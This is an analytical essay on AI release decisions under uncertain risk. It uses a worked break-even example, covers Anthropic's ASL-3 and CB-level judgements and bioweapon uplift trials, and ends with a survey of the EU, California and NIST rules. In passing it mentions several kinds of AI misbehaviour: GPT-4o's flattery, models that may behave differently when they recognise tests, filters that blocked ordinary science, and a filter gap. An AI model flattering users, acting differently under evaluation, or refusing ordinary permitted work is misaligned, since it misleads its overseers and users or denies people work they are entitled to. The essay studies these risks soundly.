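An estimate that is too vague to settle the purchase of a $100 million safeguard may also be too vague to settle whether to release the system at all. Take a system that brings 100 units of benefit a year and could cause one large harm of 20,000 units. The units could be millions of dollars or years of healthy life, as long as both sides use the same one. Release pays on average if

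yearly probability of the harm < benefit / size of the harm = 100 / 20,000 = 0.5%

If the evidence is compatible with any probability from 0.001% to 1%, the expected harm is anywhere from 0.2 to 200 units a year. The benefit is 500 times the expected harm at the low end of that range and half of it at the high end.

### Why averaging doesn't settle it

An assessor could average over the range, but the result depends on how they spread their belief across it:

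| Assumption | Average probability | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability in the range is equally likely | 0.50% | 100 |
| Every order of magnitude is equally likely | 0.14% | 29 |
| The middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is right | 0.03% | 6 |

Before rounding, the first row comes to 100.1, so an assessor who used it would narrowly reject the system. An assessor with the same test results who used the second row would release it with 71 units to spare. To choose between the rows, they would need a reason, before testing, to expect a low failure rate. The theory of structures gives engineers such a reason for a bridge, but there is no comparable theory for a language model.

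Benefits are uncertain for much the same reasons. A developer who can't predict how a model will behave in a new job can't predict its mistakes or its successes. If the yearly benefit could be anywhere from 20 to 300 units, the break-even probability ranges from 0.1% to 1.5%, and at 1.5% all the evidence favours release.

The benefit estimate also has to exclude what people would get without the release. If a rival's model already provides 80 of the 100 units, releasing this one adds only 20. The harm estimate needs the same correction, since criminals may already be using the rival's model. Errors in the two estimates can also be linked. A model that is better at biology than its tests suggested will help both vaccine researchers and attackers more than expected.

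The answer also depends on who is deciding. A developer with assets of 1,000 units can't lose more than that, however much damage its system does. If it kept all 100 units of benefit, its break-even probability would be 10%, twenty times the public's. This is a good reason for somebody else to check the estimate. Narayan (2026), the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament in October that the government can't rely solely on the companies developing these systems to assess their risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

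### Rules for deciding

These are five common rules, with what each recommends for the example:

| Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Depends on how the assessor averages over the range |
| Precaution, judging by the worst plausible case | Withhold, because 200 units of harm exceed 100 of benefit |
| Fixed threshold, such as 0.1% a year | Depends on who has to prove what |
| Staged release | Release to a few people, watch, then expand or withdraw |
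| Resilience | Reduce the damage, so that the probability matters less |

Expected value is the natural starting point because it includes what people lose when a developer holds a system back. But Kaplan and Garrick objected that it gives a 1% chance of losing 20,000 units the same value as a certain loss of 200. A society might absorb a loss of 200 every year but never recover from a loss of 20,000.

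Precaution gives more weight to irreversible harms and to scenarios missing from the assessor's list. It is hard to apply because nearly every system has a worst case that tests can't rule out, and so does withholding a system that might have sped up the treatment of a disease. One variant favours the choice that the decision-maker could regret less. In the example, release could turn out 100 units worse than withholding, and withholding could turn out 99.8 units worse than release. This variant therefore favours withholding by 0.2 units, a margin too small to give much guidance.

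Precaution also has everyday drawbacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original setting had interrupted a good deal of ordinary science. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt wastes scarce resources.

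A fixed threshold lets people agree on a limit before a finished product exists and money is at stake. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban some things outright instead of managing them. Sixteen AI developers started a similar effort for AI when they signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

But a threshold of 0.1% doesn't settle the example, because the evidence doesn't show whether the probability is above or below it. The decision therefore depends on the burden of proof. The system can be released if the rule is "release unless somebody shows the risk is too high", but not if the rule is "release only if somebody shows the risk is low enough". Moreover, most developers' thresholds concern a model's abilities, which are easier to test than probabilities of harm but are only one part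 of the risk.

If the harm grows with use, a staged release that starts with 1% of users keeps the expected harm in that stage to 2 units a year, even at the top of the range. This works well for frequent harms, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but much less well for a rare catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 1% yearly chance at full scale, a year-long trial with 1% of the users has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it, so an uneventful trial is almost no evidence that full release is safe. The developer would have to look for near misses instead. Staged release also requires that the developer can withdraw the model, which is possible if it runs on the company's own computers but not once people have downloaded the weights.

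### Reducing the damage instead of predicting it

All but the last of these rules take the 20,000 units as given. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide, produced with the support of the Montreal AI institute Mila, that starts with how to limit the damage. It separates risk, where we can estimate both likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where we can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, we may know that AI can help with certain cyber tasks without knowing how much it will increase attacks across an economy. For such cases, the guide advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and keep the ability to adapt as knowledge improves.

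In the example, if better backups and emergency plans cut the harm from 20,000 units to 5,000, the break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 2%. That is above the whole estimated range of 0.001% to 1%, so the comparison now favours release, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so defences that depend on aligning every model or keeping it from the wrong people won't be enough. Some governments are starting to put more emphasis on resilience. Narayan announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, along with stronger cyber defences for government.

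Many resilience measures are also useful even if the fears about AI are wrong. Backups, for example, restore files whether a person or a model wrote the ransomware. Resilience is weaker against harms that spread faster than people can respond, or against an AI system that undermines the people who are supposed to respond. It also takes time to build, and a hospital system may need years to replace its old computers while developers release new models every few months. If taxpayers pay for the defences, developers also have less reason to prevent the harm themselves.

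### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Régis and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may arrive too late to prevent harm.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the system's yearly probability of harm is 1%, and a 9 in 10 chance that it is 0.001%. Releasing the system now is worth about 80 units a year on average. A test that revealed the true probability would let the developer withhold the system if the probability was 1%, which would raise the average to about 90. But the system brings no benefit while it is being tested, so the gain makes up for the delay only if the system would otherwise have stayed in use for about nine times as long as the test takes. A two-month test would be worthwhile only for a model that would otherwise be in use for about 18 months, and leading developers now replace their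 models faster than that.

If the two probabilities are equally likely, though, releasing the system now has a slightly negative expected value. Delaying the release then loses no expected benefit, so any affordable test is worth waiting for. The case for waiting therefore depends on a prior judgement of how likely each probability is, which the tests did not provide.

The calculation also leaves out the harm of withdrawing a system after people have come to depend on it. Régis and colleagues report that the share of firms in OECD countries using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. A regulator who waits for conclusive data will probably have to take the system away from many more people than one who acts early.

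Slowing down is an option between releasing and stopping. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that after the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic has documented a decision to act before it had the evidence. Under its safety policy at the time, a model needed stronger protections unless the company had shown that the model was far enough below a capability threshold. The threshold in this case was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

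Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the timing of the protections. The company had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be safely below the threshold but noticed some improvement on related tasks. It then decided to protect its next top model whether or not tests showed a need, partly to find faults in the protections before they mattered. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried.

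The most direct evidence was a trial described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, an online summary of the results, the internet group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 points. The ratio of the two scores was 2.53, below the limit of 2.8.

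The internet group scored 25%, so a ratio of 2.8 would have required a score of 70%. The result was 7 points below that limit, but each score had a margin of error of 13 points. Within those margins, the ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The ratio is also an awkward measure because it can't exceed 4 when the internet group scores 25%. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* includes the objection that a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%.

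Anthropic concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg) quotes this conclusion, then asks how the company reached it. Based on this trial alone, the conclusion was right. The study was too small to rule out much, and the later laboratory trial with novices suggests that a written plan is far from a weapon.

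The protections included classifiers that checked requests and replies in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic offered rewards to people who found ways around them, and it limited how fast data could leave its systems so that stealing the very large file of weights would take a long time. It expected some false alarms and extra computing costs. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company might remove the measures if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

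This was an easier decision than whether to release the model. In the example, suppose such protections reduce the benefit by 5 of the 100 units and halve the probability of harm. They are worth adding if the probability of harm without them is above 0.05%, a tenth of the break-even point for release. Developers can therefore be justified in adding protections even when the evidence of risk is too weak to justify withholding the model, especially if they can remove the protections later.

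Safeguards also have to be switched on to reduce risk. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company disclosed in August 2026 that there had been an 11-month gap in filtering, and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. Probably few of those contractors wanted a weapon, but an assessor who takes a safeguard's test score as its real effect can be badly wrong. A classifier that blocks 95% of dangerous exchanges lets 5% through, but if it covers only 90% of the traffic, 14.5% get through.

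### The judgements of late 2026

The version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 relies less on thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of one of the company's system cards (the documents that developers publish with new models). For chemical and biological weapons, the policy now uses two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

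Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict, because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic's working assumption is now that the danger it could not rule out in 2025 is real, though this doesn't show that Opus 4 already posed it.

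*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes mixed biology results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. However, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the originality of its ideas. Anthropic kept it below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it, and doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance.

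Two other decisions show how much the approach leaves to judgement. In the first, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second level of risk for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test was too easy for current models and used simulated people. The second decision concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In September Anthropic said its measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development. In November METR estimated the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes the decision not to treat Mythos 5.2 as having crossed that threshold.

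In 2025 Anthropic treated a result just short of a limit as if the model had reached it. In 2026 it treated a model as within the limit even though the estimate, about 1.9, was close to the doubling it had mentioned. There may be good reasons for the difference. The protections of 2025 were ready and fairly cheap, and the company may know more about its own research than METR does. But a reader of the published documents can't tell how close to a limit a result has to be before Anthropic treats the limit as reached.

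After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its argument, in the August *Risk Report* (2026), consists of eight main claims with verdicts such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The company lists four ways it could be wrong, including that abilities may change suddenly with scale and that its models may be more aware of testing than it believes. This account is more candid than most, but the break-even formula needs numerical probabilities. Suppose a disaster needs three independent things to go wrong, each of them "somewhat unlikely". The probability of disaster is 0.1% if a reader takes that phrase to mean 10%, but 6.4% if they take it to mean 40%.

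### Whether the evidence should be public

Cotra, who works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that people can't settle such disputes while the evidence stays inside the companies. Many proposals would have outside evaluators verify a developer's safety claims. Cotra considers this premature because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra would instead have investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

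Cotra gives three reasons for publication. Developers learn about one another's safety work mainly from publications, since private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult. Publication also brings in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less from rapid development than the companies' employees do. Finally, it lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator visits a company and reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company could hire a friendly evaluator.

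Full openness isn't practical. METR described its methods when it investigated how OpenAI's models had entered Hugging Face's systems, but it did not publish its prompts or code. For weapons, openness is also a security problem. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the details of the attacks it was most worried about, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise them. Cotra's argument is about loss of control, and it is strongest there because publication helps criminals less. For biology, the "tiered disclosure" that Jackson and colleagues recommend seems a better fit, with regulators and vetted researchers seeing more than the public.

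Publishing the evidence would let two people who interpret it differently find out whether they disagree about the probability, the size of the harm or the burden of proof. Mowshowitz could challenge the November decisions only because some of the numbers were public. Publication would not, however, narrow the range in the example.

### The comparison with medicines

Doctors use many treatments without fully understanding how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still debate how the drugs cause unconsciousness. So not understanding how training data shapes a language model's behaviour can't by itself be a reason to reject the model.

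For medicines, randomised trials make up for much of that ignorance. Patients are assigned to the drug at random, so the two groups have no systematic differences except the treatment, even in characteristics that nobody measured. If the difference in recovery is too large to be due to chance, the drug caused it, whatever the mechanism. The trial also measures what happens to people, whereas most AI tests measure only the model's answers. The virus-making trial with novices is unusual in having gone further.

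Drug trials, like tests of AI systems, miss most rare harms, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Trials also miss harms that nobody looks for. For example, companies sold thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it.

Aspirin is the same molecule that Bayer sold in 1899, so every new patient adds to the same body of evidence. Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, just under ten weeks later. Even if an eight-week trial of Mythos 5.1, like the one with novices, had begun on release day, it would have left less than two weeks for analysis before the next version came out.

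A drug also has a stated dose for a stated condition, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. A trial showing that a model improves pupils' essays would be no evidence about its effect on computer crime. A trial that followed only users would also miss the people harmed by a hacker who used the model. Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

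Evidence from earlier versions of a product can sometimes still apply when the product is replaced often. Manufacturers change the strains in influenza vaccines from year to year, and regulators don't require a large new trial each time. This is possible because the production process stays much the same and antibody levels in the blood give a rough indication of protection. For AI, no quick measurement on a new model yet reliably predicts the harm it will do in use, and developers change the production process as well as the product.

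The comparison works best for a fixed version of a model in a narrow job. A hospital could freeze one version of a system that helps sort emergency patients, use it in a randomly chosen half of its clinics, and compare patients' health between the two groups. The hospital would not need to know how the training data produced the system's behaviour, but it would have to repeat at least part of the trial before accepting an update. Kapoor and colleagues observe that clinical trials may limit how quickly AI improves medicine, and they want research on making drug testing faster. Trials of AI systems need the same research, because they have to finish before the developer replaces the model.

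### What laws and official guidance ask

Medicines regulators can refuse to approve a drug. The main official documents on advanced AI ask developers to assess their risks, but leave most of the judgement about what is acceptable to them:

| Document | What it asks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Estimate severe risks, set criteria for accepting them and proceed only if the model meets the criteria | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act |
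| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| NIST's framework | Choose a level of risk tolerance and manage risks to it | Voluntary, under revision |

The European Union published the Code in July 2025 for developers of general-purpose models. Under its strictest part, developers of the most advanced models have to describe measurable levels of risk, say which they will accept, and leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. The margin directly addresses the problem in the example, but the Code doesn't specify its size. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts haven't agreed on its meaning. The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power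 to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm a single incident could cause, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident. The largest developers must publish the thresholds they use, explain how they assess them and report serious incidents to the state. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. In September 2026, Anthropic listed this law and the EU Code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

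NIST comes closest to giving a rule for when to stop. It says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risk. It doesn't say how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as present, and it accepts that its framework may not yet be usable where nobody can specify a tolerable level of risk.

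None of these three documents contains a number comparable to the one-in-a-billion limit that Butler and Finelli considered for aircraft. Under SB 53, one developer could accept a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and another could refuse anything above 0.001%, and both would comply if they published their thresholds and kept to them.
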